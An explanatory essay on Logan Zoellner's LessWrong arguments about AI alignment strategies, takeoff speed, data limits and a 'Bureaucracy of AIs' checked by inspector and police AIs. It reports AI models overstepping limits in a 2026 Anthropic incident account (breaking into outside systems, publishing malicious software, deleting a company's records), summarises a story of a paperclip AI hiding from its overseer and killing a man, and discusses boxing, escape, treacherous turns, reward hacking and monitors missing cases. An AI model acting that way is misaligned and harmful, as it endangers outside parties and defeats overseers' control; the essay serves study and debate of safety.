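# Logan Zoellner's arguments on LessWrong about AI risk

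## Who is Logan Zoellner, and how did he rate the ways to align AI?

Logan Zoellner writes about artificial intelligence on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk whose technical AI posts also appear on the Alignment Forum. Since 2022 he has argued there that people have several workable ways to make advanced AI safe if progress is not too sudden, and that pausing the largest training runs could make it more sudden. He says he has a background in formal mathematics and cryptography and has applied machine learning to practical problems for more than ten years. He told readers not to let this background make them trust his opinion too much, and to count that opinion as one data point.

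Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend or value, without catastrophic side effects. LessWrong members worry about systems far more capable than people, because people might not recover from a single serious mistake with one. The time available to find and fix mistakes depends on the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond it. Some members expect "foom", a takeoff of minutes to days. The people Zoellner called extreme foom sceptics in 2022 expected takeoff to last a few years, or as much as a decade.

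The mood on LessWrong was bleak in spring 2022. On 1 April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published his "Death with Dignity" post. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should work for small improvements in very poor odds. He measured those improvements in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. When p is tiny, doubling it adds about one bit to the log odds, whether it goes from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.001% to 0.002%, so work can count as progress even if the chance of survival stays close to zero.

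A reply on the forum, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the post as three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible strategy, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and that "dying with dignity" is the right frame of mind for doing so. The reply took the first two claims as given and objected to the third as demotivating, while Zoellner objected to the first.

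### The twelve strategies

Zoellner rated ways to align AI in a May 2022 survey, *Various Alignment Strategies (and how likely they are to work)*. It covers twelve strategies, the last of which he added after a commenter asked for it.

| Strategy | The idea | Zoellner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proof | Define safe behaviour mathematically and prove that a design never departs from it | Will not work |
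| Trial and error | Fix failures as they appear, as engineers do now | Likelier than MIRI thinks, "but still not great" |
| Clever utility function | Write down the right goal for the AI to maximise | Not likely |
| Aligned by definition | Trust that any superintelligence will be kind, or at least interesting | Depends on the meaning of "aligned" |
| Human brain emulation | Simulate a human brain on a computer | Next to impossible |
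| Join the machines | Connect human brains to computers | "Sort of" |
| The Plan | Develop a theory of agency, then build on it | Better than 50/50, on John Wentworth's estimate |
| Bureaucracy of AIs | Have many AIs with separate roles compete and check one another | Much better than 50/50 if takeoff lasts even a few years |
| AI boxing | Confine the AI, for example to a single text terminal | "Not a chance" |
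| AI aligning AI | Ask a superintelligence to solve the problem | A last resort, but worth trying under foom |
| Table-flipping | Stop everyone else from building superintelligence by some drastic act, to buy time | Modest chance; he advises against it |
| Tool AI | Build AI that answers questions and has no aims of its own | Depends; probably safe for narrow uses |

Zoellner gives lower ratings to plans that a single mistake can ruin. Boxing is the clearest case, because he thinks an ordinary user will eventually let the AI out. He also says that even vigilant researchers have repeatedly failed to keep a superintelligence in its box. This is weak evidence, since no superintelligence existed in 2022. In the demonstrations, a person played the AI, and Yudkowsky, who ran the best-known ones, kept the transcripts private. Zoellner is also not wholly consistent about boxing, since he supposes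 in his discussion of table-flipping that the owner of a boxed superintelligence could probably destroy every rival without letting the AI out.

Zoellner thinks tool AI has the same problem as boxing. He expects that a system asked how to build an aligned AI would develop parts that reason about agency and about their own confinement. But he thinks people could safely build a stock-price predictor with no network connection and a fixed list of permitted stocks.

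He also gives low ratings to plans that need technology he thinks won't be ready in time. Brain emulation would give a machine human values, but he considers it much harder than building superintelligence, and it would serve the values of whoever was emulated. He says the first human-level AI will not look like a person, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds. A commenter disputed the analogy, arguing that general learning systems tend to converge on similar designs, so researchers might work out how human values form and reproduce that process in a machine without copying a brain. Zoellner considers brain–computer links more feasible, but he has doubts about who would get them first and whether those people would stay sane.

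Zoellner puts The Plan and the Bureaucracy of AIs at the top of his list. The Plan is alignment researcher John Wentworth's agenda to do enough mathematics to understand agents in general, then use the results. Zoellner compares it to the work behind powered flight, the atom bomb and the moon landing. He says he has nothing to add to Wentworth's own estimate of better than even odds, so the rating is Wentworth's forecast for his own programme. Zoellner likes the Bureaucracy because people could start on it at once, whereas rival plans begin by learning something fundamental about AI that nobody yet knows. The Plan also begins that way, which fits poorly with its high rating.

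Most of Zoellner's other ratings depend on takeoff speed. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence took a hundred years, he would be extremely confident in plain trial and error. He thinks even a decade is too short for that, but a few years would be enough for competing AIs with well-designed checks to work. He concludes that several approaches have a good chance of working in a slow or moderate takeoff. In a fast one, he would ask a superintelligence to solve alignment if nobody had a better idea, and he says Yudkowsky's views on that scenario probably deserve more credit than his own.

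The speed of takeoff explains only part of the disagreement. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky gave a rule for discounting hopeful plans in an untested field like this one. Under his rule, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has no chance in practice, and one that looks certain even to him has perhaps a 50% chance. This would reduce Zoellner's "much better than 50/50" to very little at any speed of takeoff. Zoellner shows no calculation for his figure, and Yudkowsky's discount is a judgement from experience with hard engineering, so the two numbers mostly reflect how much trouble each man expects from problems nobody has thought of.

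Another commenter raised a problem with rating the strategies one by one. Engineers can combine some of them, such as trial and error, a better-chosen goal and the results of The Plan. Others, including the Bureaucracy and tool AI, could succeed completely and still leave someone else free to build a dangerous system on a different design, unless the first aligned superintelligence prevents it. If such a project has a 60% chance of working, the world's chance of surviving is therefore well below 60%.

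### Are formal proofs worthless?

Zoellner is most critical of formal proof, the approach closest to his own training. He cites a saying from cryptography that any system formally proved secure is not secure. Every proof relies on assumptions, and sooner or later one of them turns out to be false. For example, a user may repeat a key that the proof assumed would be fresh, or a device that was assumed to be sealed may leak information through its power use or timing.

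A commenter thought Zoellner had this backwards. If a proof is valid, the system can fail only where an assumption fails, which leaves much less to guard than the whole system. Someone may still look through the window and read the decrypted message, but the proof has ruled out other routes. Zoellner answered that the fair comparison was with systems that experts have tested hard but not proven secure. He said the one-time pad is perfectly secure in theory, but AES, the standard cipher for everyday encryption, is much better in practice. Having both a proof and the testing would be better still.

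The pad makes a good test because its proof is short. Sender and receiver share a random key k as long as the message m. The sender transmits c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ adds two strings of bits position by position without carrying. For any given c, every message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about m except its length. Now suppose the sender uses k again. The eavesdropper adds the two ciphertexts and the key cancels out:

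c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

What remains is two messages laid over each other, and a codebreaker can often separate them using the regularities of ordinary language.

The commenter is right about the logic. Reusing the key doesn't make the proof false, because the sender has broken a condition that the proof states openly, and anyone auditing the system would know to check that condition first. But Zoellner has a point about the practice. A one-time pad needs a secret key as long as all the traffic it will ever encrypt, and somebody has to deliver that key safely beforehand. The commenter suggested sending out a drone with a hard drive full of random data and keeping a copy at base, which works until the random data runs out. AES needs only a short key, and its users rely on the fact that cryptographers attacked it for two decades without finding a practical break.

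Zoellner also suggested that AES would gain its missing proof if someone settled P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. (He wrote "P=NP" and presumably meant the opposite.) But a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough, because it would show only that certain problems become hard in the worst case as they grow without limit. AES has keys of fixed length, and its users need nearly every key to be hard to find.

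The analogy is weaker when applied to AI. AES earned its reputation because attackers could try repeatedly to break it, and a successful attack in the early years would have done little harm. Zoellner himself objects to trial and error because one failure may be enough to end everything. If he is right, nobody can test the first superintelligence the way cryptographers tested AES, except to the extent that testing weaker systems is a fair test of stronger ones.

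His second argument is that competition works against proofs, because a developer who insists on them will finish later, and with a weaker machine, than one who does not. His example is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but runs millions of times slower than ordinary computing. That slowness comes from calculating on encrypted data, whereas proving something about a program takes effort before the program runs and need not slow it down. A weaker version of the argument survives, since proving anything useful about a large neural network is hard and might force its makers into a simpler design. This is a reason to doubt proof as a complete solution, but it falls well short of justifying "it won't work" for proof as one safeguard among several.

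### Would a universe of paperclips be dull?

"Aligned by definition" covers two hopes. One comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that a truly rational being treats others as it would want everyone to act. Zoellner takes this idea seriously, and notes that people care more about nature as they grow richer. But he would not rely on it for human survival, because an AI might wipe people out before it became wise enough to regret it, as people now regret the extinction of the dodo.

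The other hope leaves human survival out of the definition. Zoellner wrote that someone who wants only a future full of interesting things is almost guaranteed to be happy with superintelligence, "but also probably dead". The standard counterexample on LessWrong is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips because someone gave it that goal. Yudkowsky had argued that most such maximisers would explore their options briefly and then repeat the best one forever. A commenter on the survey similarly argued that people make art because evolution left them with a jumble of separate drives, and that an AI without that jumble might settle on one optimal method and never try another.

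Zoellner replied that boredom isn't peculiar to humans. Any agent that wants to do well must divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better, and he regards boredom as evolution's approximation of the best way to do that. He said that coastguards and fruit flies both search in Lévy flights, patterns of many short moves broken by an occasional long one, because this is mathematically a better way to search. A superintelligence would have a better approximation and therefore "better boredom". He added that some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers every case. If any of these problems matter for making paperclips, he argued, the maximiser will never run out of interesting mathematics.

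The weak point is how long the exploring lasts. In the textbook version of the problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. Under the best strategies, the number of times the gambler tries the inferior machines grows only with the logarithm of the total number of plays, so the share of plays used for exploring shrinks towards zero. Good explorers keep exploring while there is something left to find out, but whether a maximiser would run out of unknowns is in dispute.

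One commenter used games to argue that a maximiser's behaviour would become monotonous. Weak players have few coherent strategies and middling players have many, but near-perfect players have few again. Chess endgame databases, which contain provably perfect play, are full of winning moves that nobody can explain. He thought undecidable problems changed little, because an agent can usually avoid the hard cases. Zoellner countered that a maximiser would look less like perfect Go than like a tool-assisted speedrun, in which enthusiasts use software to finish a video game in the fewest possible frames. The commenter replied that in many such runs the character twitches on the spot for half a minute and then jumps to the victory screen. He said that working out the trick is interesting once, but that quadrillions of repetitions would follow.

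Zoellner conceded that the result would be far less interesting if physics offers some comparable trick, such as a way to tile space with paperclips at the speed of light. He suspected that Go, like noughts and crosses, becomes dull under perfect play, and he proposed sorting games by whether this happens. By the end, his claim depended on the universe being a game that does not become dull.

He made the longer case in a story, *The Last Paperclip*. In an opening note, he calls it a steelman, the strongest version he can build of a position he may not hold, and says he does not advocate anyone making a paperclip maximiser. In 2051 a benevolent AI called D governs the solar system. A recluse on a distant comet wants a paperclip and starts up a new AI, called A, but leaves out the line of code that would have given it human values. The new AI hides from D, manoeuvres the man into leaving the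 solar system, kills him 44 years later and goes to war with D across the galaxy.

A's later life is varied because of physical limits. Signals take so long to cross billions of light years that its parts cannot stay coordinated, and they drift into near-religious quarrels over the best probe design. Some probes explore and others fight, and they tell one another stories because stories carry useful information back to the whole. But for immense stretches of A's story, nothing happens. The last probe spends most of its existence coasting without thought or sitting beside a black hole, gathering enough radiation for one more paperclip every few aeons.

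The argument persuaded one reader that any AI whose goal required production on a galactic scale would be well above boring. Another thought it missed Yudkowsky's meaning. Anyone can write a good story about such a universe, this reader objected, but nobody inside it would be enjoying anything, because the people would be dead and the maximiser probably couldn't feel. Zoellner had partly answered this under the survey, where he read Yudkowsky's theory of consciousness as implying that an agent that reasons well about coalitions of other agents would also have experiences. That answer depends heavily on a theory that few philosophers would accept as settled.

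A third reader expected the probes to evolve by natural selection, with those that preferred survival to paperclips killing the rest and starting a new cycle of life. A reply pointed out that selection needs copying errors that affect fitness, and enough generations to act on them. A careful maximiser could check each copy with a cryptographic signature and fill the universe in a few generations. Zoellner admitted to giving D a head start so that the war would never end. He said that A stays clever only while it has rivals, and that how many it would meet depends on how common intelligent life is.

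### His later comments

The Alignment Forum collects his shorter contributions under *All of Logan Zoellner's Comments + Replies*. In one comment from around the time of the survey, when programmers were trying out the AI coding assistant Copilot, Zoellner agreed that such tools speed up AI development. But he took them as a sign of slow or moderate takeoff, because a slow human step limits how fast the whole process can run. Later he doubted that a shortage of training data would hold AI back, and he argued that a system's architecture matters more for safety than the goal its makers train it on. In the debate over pausing large training runs, he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving during a pause.

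Zoellner's latest comments date from about 2024, judging by their mentions of GPT-4 and a version of Google's Gemini that could take in ten million tokens of text. He argued in them that a transformer, the network design behind such models, would never match human general intelligence by itself, because it could not notice its own mistakes and backtrack. But he thought it was about 90% of the way there and still needed trial and error, long-term memory and a few general rules of thumb.

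He withdrew none of his 2022 verdicts in these comments, and his reading of Copilot supports the condition he had attached to them. His opponents moved further from his position. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Its first priority was now public communication and policy, and it placed more hope than before in agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

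## Why did he expect alignment to be manageable, and who disagreed?

Zoellner's optimism depended partly on beliefs about how AI systems work. He thought designers could make a system safe by limiting what it can do, and he expected progress to stay gradual while people did part of the work. In other threads, he predicted what language models would and would not learn. Readers disputed all of this at the time, and events in 2025 and 2026 have tested some of it.

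### Does a system's design matter more than its goal?

In 2022 Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, asked on the forum which loss function would produce a brain-like AGI that was definitely not trying to exterminate humanity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. A loss function is the quantity that training adjusts a model to reduce, such as its error in predicting the next word.

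Zoellner thought this was the wrong question. He replied that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture, meaning how it is built and what it can do, than on its loss function. He added that probably no loss function would stay aligned "under infinite optimization pressure". For example, he considered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, safe because it could not plan, act on the world or change its own code.

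He backed the claim with a thought experiment about reinforcement learning, in which a designer rewards an agent for good results and training makes it better at earning the reward. Suppose Byrnes picks the reward and Zoellner then builds the agent. Zoellner said he could always build one that earns far more than some baseline agent and also destroys the world. Now suppose Zoellner builds the agent first and Byrnes may pick any reward he likes. Zoellner said there are designs that would be useful with the right reward and would never destroy the world with any reward. If D(A, R) means that agent A destroys the world when its reward is R, the two claims are:

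for every R there is an A such that D(A, R)

there is an A such that, for every R, not D(A, R)

If both claims hold, no reward is enough to make a system safe, but some designs are. The first claim is easier to satisfy than it looks because the agent only has to beat a baseline, not earn the highest possible reward. It could do well for a year and then turn destructive. Subtracting an enormous amount of reward for killing people might prevent this, but only if someone could write that penalty in a form a computer can measure. Zoellner thought most superintelligent systems could destroy the world and still score well on any reward people could specify with current techniques.

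Replying to Zoellner, Byrnes objected mainly to the word "useful". If it means only "not completely useless", he argued, the second claim is true but trivial, since a very weak agent would satisfy it. If it means powerful enough to lead to AGI, Zoellner was claiming a complete solution to AGI safety, and Byrnes wanted to see the details. He agreed that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its reward alone. But his question had already specified the architecture, a set of learning algorithms like those in the brain, so he didn't see how that point answered it.

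Byrnes also doubted that architecture and the loss function could be separated so neatly. If architecture means 96 layers instead of 112, he thought the loss function mattered far more. If it means something larger, such as a model of the world joined to a part that learns from rewards, he thought it mattered a great deal, but each part has its own loss function. Zoellner said there was "probably" no loss function that would stay safe under unlimited optimisation, while Byrnes would say only "maybe". His example was people, almost none of whom want to exterminate humanity. He was sceptical that a much cleverer person with the same upbringing and social instincts would come to want it, though he said he didn't know.

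The stock-price predictor in Zoellner's survey falls between Byrnes's two readings, because it would be worth money but could do little harm under any reward. But it is nowhere near AGI, so the objection holds for the systems that worried both men.

The leading models of 2026 lack most of the limits that reassured Zoellner about GPT-3. They work as agents, planning a series of steps and carrying them out with software tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how four of its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

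Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. An unreleased research model got into other people's accounts but stopped once it identified them as real.

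Anthropic found no attempt to hide the actions and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. It blamed the models' recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. This fits Zoellner's view fairly well, since the models were only trying to complete an exercise and the harm came from what they could reach.

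The follow-up tests fit Byrnes's view better. Anthropic put several models into a simulated exercise that they couldn't solve without going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to the reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning. So training made a large difference among systems with similar capabilities, although Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

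Zoellner was probably right that GPT-3's limits kept it safe. But those limits also made it less useful, and developers removed them as soon as they could. An argument that AI is safe because of its architecture therefore needs a design that stays safe after people give it the ability to plan and act. Outside checks help only in part. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the Mythos 5 case, but a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed that case, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

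### Do AI assistants point to a slow takeoff?

Zoellner's ratings also depended on takeoff speed, and in 2022 he thought he had new evidence about it. In *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, the podcaster Michaël Trazzi (2022) had described a feedback loop he called "AI Helping Humans with AI", in which AI helps people build better AI, which then helps them more. If an assistant such as Copilot completes 1% of the lines of code correctly, programmers work about 1% faster, so the next version arrives sooner and completes more. He expected a takeoff of months or years, with people involved until the AI might be able to improve itself without them. If one company ran the loop in secret, it would look like foom to everyone outside.

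A commenter noted that the loop speeds up only if each version is not much harder to develop than the last, but programmers usually find that further improvements get harder. Someone replied that a more useful assistant attracts more users and so collects more data to learn from.

In his reply to Trazzi, Zoellner based his case for a slower takeoff on Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl devised to show how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

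S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In Zoellner's argument, the human researcher was the slow part of the work, which limits how much faster machines can speed up the whole. If half of a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster, that half takes half an hour and the other half still takes five hours. The job then takes five and a half hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine could only double the speed.

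Trazzi replied that the important question was how easily AI labour can replace human labour. Programmers using Copilot looked to him like a case of replacement, and he thought big companies were shorter of skilled researchers than of money. In Amdahl's terms, he was saying that p would not stay fixed. If AI takes over nine of the ten hours at ten times the speed, the job takes 1.9 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. If it takes over all ten, human work no longer limits the speedup.

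OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows p rising at one company. In October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

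These are success rates on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure the share of all research work that AI can do. As a rough illustration, if they did, and if the agents took no time at all, the greatest possible speed-up would have risen from about 1.3 times in March to about 1.9 times in October. The speed-up would still be modest because of the slow human part that Zoellner described. But that part would have shrunk by almost a third in seven months, and nothing in his argument implies that it would stop shrinking. Trazzi had also suggested that AI labour might come to look like capital, something a company pays for or invests in. OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen put the heaviest use at $23,000.

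Zoellner also argued against foom, the idea that AI progress would explode at a critical level of ability. As he described the case for it, computers as clever as people could build better computers, which would build better ones still. He took Copilot as direct evidence against such a critical level, because it was far below human level and already helped people advance AI. He suggested that AI progress resembles ordinary economic growth, in which more resources bring faster results.

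A commenter answered that the threshold might lie further ahead, and that a period of AI assistance might be a step towards it. This seems right. Copilot is evidence against a theory in which AI contributes nothing to its own development until the explosion begins, and Trazzi agreed that it should make that theory less credible. But it is little evidence for or against a theory in which AI assists people for several years and then no longer needs them, because both that theory and Zoellner's predict a tool like Copilot in 2022.

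### Would language models run out of data?

In *A Data limited future* (2022), Donald Hobson imagined a world in which AI can learn anything for which enough examples exist, and nothing else. It can make short videos and drive cars, but it can't make breakthroughs in AI research because people have made too few for it to learn from. Hobson thought the world might stay like this for more than a decade, until someone found a method that needed far less data.

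Zoellner strongly doubted that data would hold AI back. He pointed out that people learn from much less text than Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or word fragments. He said that YouTube alone held over a hundred times as much data as the available text, and that better training techniques would let models learn more from the same data. His strongest point was self-play, in which a system produces its own data by practising, as game-playing programs do against themselves. He called the supply of such data "literally limitless".

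The commenter tailcalled added that it is limitless only for things a system can practise or simulate efficiently. George Wang objected to the comparison with people, arguing that evolution had in effect trained them for millions of years before birth. Another reader doubted how much evolution could have passed on, since it all has to fit in a single cell.

When Hobson said that AI of this kind would not advance fundamental physics or design a fusion reactor, Zoellner asked why these did not count as self-play too, since computers can simulate both. Hobson replied that a person uses a simulation to learn about reality and adjusts it where it is inaccurate, while a neural network looks for whatever scores well, including designs that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. Researchers now call this reward hacking, and Anthropic says reducing it becomes harder as models advance.

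Zoellner made two of his ideas easy to test. He said he would be mildly surprised if a large enough language model could not solve every problem in three collections. One collection came from the Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates with twelve problems that most entrants fail to solve. He then asked whether an AI with perfect Putnam scores should also be superhuman at the Yang–Mills mass gap problem. Yang–Mills theory provides the equations that physicists use for the forces inside the atomic nucleus. The problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is to construct a mathematically rigorous quantum version of the theory and prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

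Hobson was unsure whether the Putnam system would work at all, because twenty years of contests provide only 240 problems to train on. He accepted that an AI could practise formal proofs by itself, since a computer can check each one. The hard part would be learning how mathematicians' loose descriptions correspond to formal statements. He thought such a system might help with the mass gap if a physicist made the question precise and assembled the answers, but he did not expect it to read a description of the problem and return a publishable solution.

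Zoellner was right about the Putnam. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest. The startup Axiom's system then solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 contest, some of them after the time limit, with proofs that a computer could check. The mass gap was still open in late November 2026, when Yam News listed it among the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Hobson has therefore been right about that example so far, but not about the wider argument, because AI's skill at contests has carried over to research. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, though Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

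The data for these mathematical skills came largely from the source Zoellner had emphasised, the models' own attempts at problems. A checker picks out the correct answers, and training makes the methods that produced them more likely. In a comment on Hobson's post, Vladimir Nesov proposed a similar approach, in which models would learn from their own "effortful multistep thoughts" about human text as well as from the text itself. He warned that such data could gradually change a model's goals.

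Hobson's concern about data still appears in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, which argues that present methods draw on a stock of human skill that will run out once AI passes human level. AI would then have to create better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because reinforcement learning already produces some superhuman-quality data.

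### Can a transformer solve a Sudoku?

By about 2024 Zoellner was less confident about language models, or at least about transformers without added parts. He wrote that a transformer would never "figure something out" as a person does. Someone who has just learned the rules of Sudoku fills in squares at random, notices what works, forms rules of thumb and eventually works out a complete method. He thought a transformer that had never seen the puzzle could not do this, because it only predicts the next token and cannot notice a mistake and go back.

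Trazzi had explained in a post that if a model has a fixed chance of error at each token and never corrects itself, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls exponentially with length. With a 1% chance of error per token, it gets through 100 tokens correctly about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Trazzi passed on a remedy suggested by the AI researcher Jared Kaplan, which was to let the model write bad code until it works, as people do.

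The alignment researcher Abram Demski replied to Zoellner that he had meant transformers with the extra parts companies were already adding to them, not a transformer by itself, and admitted that he had not made this clear. Zoellner's view was similar. He thought "a very small wrapper" might be enough for Sudoku, with the transformer suggesting moves and a planning program handling the backtracking. He cited AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, as an example. He put the transformer at about 90% of the way to AGI, but added that no amount of scale alone would supply the rest.

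Matt Goldenberg, another forum member, thought the right prompt might be enough. Zoellner agreed that this was possible in theory but not in practice. GPT-4 could not even play noughts and crosses, he said, and users of the prediction market Manifold had spent a year failing to get it to carry out a method for Sudoku. Serious backtracking would be far worse. The chess program Stockfish examines millions of positions for each move, and a transformer doing the same would have to keep them all in its attention window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. He estimated the training cost as

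parameters × (size of one position × number of positions)²

and concluded that nobody could train such a model this century.

The formula overstates the computation required. In a standard transformer, the squared term grows with the number of layers times their width (about 1.2 million for GPT-3), not with the number of parameters (175 billion). Zoellner was still right that the method would be absurdly wasteful. At 64 tokens per position, a million positions would need a context window of 64 million tokens. But a good problem-solver doesn't keep every failed attempt in view, and an agent that needs an exhaustive search can write a program to do it.

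Goldenberg then asked what would happen if someone filled Gemini's ten-million-token window with Sudoku rules and examples, and pointed out each mistake the model made. He thought it might learn the general method, but wasn't sure. Another user, AnthonyC, doubted that worked Sudoku examples would help with a related puzzle called hidouku. He thought people do well at new games because they keep changing what they treat as a unit, from a single box to a row to the whole board, and that someone might be able to explain this to a model in words.

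The ability to backtrack eventually came mostly from training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out long working before they answer, and their developers reward them for correct results. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model had learned this way to re-examine its own steps and try another approach, without worked examples to copy. R1-Zero was still a transformer producing one token at a time. Zoellner was right that bigger models alone would not be enough and that trial and error was missing, but wrong that a transformer could not notice its own mistakes. This result also counts against his earlier claim about architecture, since developers largely kept the network's design and changed what they trained it for.

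It is unclear how dependable the ability is. The research model in Anthropic's account tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later recognized its error and stopped the attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued attacking.

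## Could many human-level AIs be safer than one superintelligence?

Zoellner's most developed approach would keep each AI at about human level and get extra ability from the way people organise them. He sketched it in his May 2022 survey, then described it in more detail in *Bureaucracy of AIs* (2022). The plan starts with an oracle AI, which only answers questions, and combines many such AIs into a single, more capable oracle. JustisMills, a LessWrong user, edited the draft and disagreed with much of it, and Zoellner included the objections and his replies in the post.

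### How would the Bureaucracy work?

The AIs at the start must be "weakly aligned", by which Zoellner means that their makers have done everything a competent researcher would obviously do. They have posed ethical dilemmas to each AI and approved of its answers. It cooperates when they switch it off. Its training aims at useful, truthful answers and doesn't push it hard towards any other goal. It can't inspect or change its own code or communicate freely with the outside world, it shows no fear of death, and if possible it barely has a concept of "me".

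Zoellner would also exclude any AI that dramatically exceeds people at every task, though an AI could still beat them at many tasks. He suggested choosing the model size at which an AI scores 1590 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college admission test. But exam scores turned out to be a poor guide to general ability. GPT-4 scored 1410 in 2023, yet Zoellner later complained that it couldn't play noughts and crosses.

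In the simplest Bureaucracy, one AI answers a question and another checks the answer for errors and risks. A larger one has managers that divide the problem, problem solvers that work on the pieces, collators that combine the results, and inspectors that check everyone else's work. It also has police AIs that enforce rules meant to prevent a treacherous turn, where an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it can succeed. Since the police need watching too, Zoellner wanted to use game theory to arrange the roles so that no AI could act without oversight.

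People review a small share of the messages between the AIs. In a comment under the survey, Zoellner added that some AIs would compete to produce plans, others to explain how dangerous those plans were, and human reviewers would make the final decision on whether to approve each plan. He imagined something like futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme in which voters choose the goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them.

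The finished oracle should not deceive anyone, and it should warn users of hazards in its answers. If someone asks for a dangerous nanobot design and the oracle can't find a safe one, it should refuse. But Zoellner sets a low minimum standard for "not catastrophically misaligned", which is a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people.

### Companies, armies and blockchains

Zoellner took the idea from human institutions. He wrote in the survey that superintelligent beings already live on Earth, such as Google, the US military and Ethereum. People manage them with rules, checks and balances and, if all else fails, bargaining. These methods work by dividing something large and dangerous into parts that people can understand. A commenter replied that big organisations are merely big and often make utterly stupid decisions.

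Zoellner accepted that bureaucracies are inefficient, but said people build in some of that inefficiency to keep bureaucracies under control. He also expected his version to avoid some of the usual faults because it would exist to answer one question and then stop.

His other model was the DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. Its rules run as code on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. Members vote, often under pseudonyms, and the code carries out the result. Because thieves constantly attack DAOs, Zoellner thought they were the closest thing available to a world full of unfriendly AIs. He reasoned that if a DAO could work reliably under such attacks, which he called "a big if", weakly aligned AIs should be easy to manage.

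The record was already mixed. In April 2022, weeks before the survey, someone borrowed about a billion dollars for a single transaction and used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The borrower then voted to hand over the project's funds, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The code counted the votes correctly, but the voting rule offered no protection against someone who controlled most of them.

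### Is there safety in numbers?

Zoellner's main safety argument has a similar weakness. Suppose that after testing an AI, its makers are 99% confident that it won't deceive them or turn on them. He said the remaining 1% may be far too much for a single superintelligence, because using it for hundreds of tasks would make ruin nearly certain. If every task carries a separate 1% risk, the chance of at least one betrayal in 300 tasks is

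1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

In a Bureaucracy, he argued, one betrayal does much less damage because the other AIs notice and report it.

He gave no figure for how much this helps, but an example shows what the argument needs. Suppose a disaster requires three particular AIs to defect together: a problem solver, the inspector that checks its work and the police AI that watches them both. If each has a 1% chance of defecting and the chances are independent, the chance that all three defect is

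0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But if the three are copies of one model and fail for the same reason, all of them defect whenever one does, and the chance stays near 1%.

Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit. If a tenth of each AI's 1% risk comes from a cause common to all of them, the chance that all three defect together is about 0.1%, a thousand times what it would be if their risks were independent. Adding even dozens more checkers would hardly reduce it.

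So Zoellner needs the AIs to fail independently. JustisMills described the design as one human-level intelligence copied dozens of times and tuned for different roles, and Zoellner did not dispute this. His own 1% makes independent failure doubtful. When someone is 99% confident in a model after testing it, the remaining doubt is mostly about the model itself, for example whether it has a tendency to deceive that the tests missed. If it does, every copy has it. Copies help only with failures that vary from one run to the next, such as a reaction to an oddly worded task.

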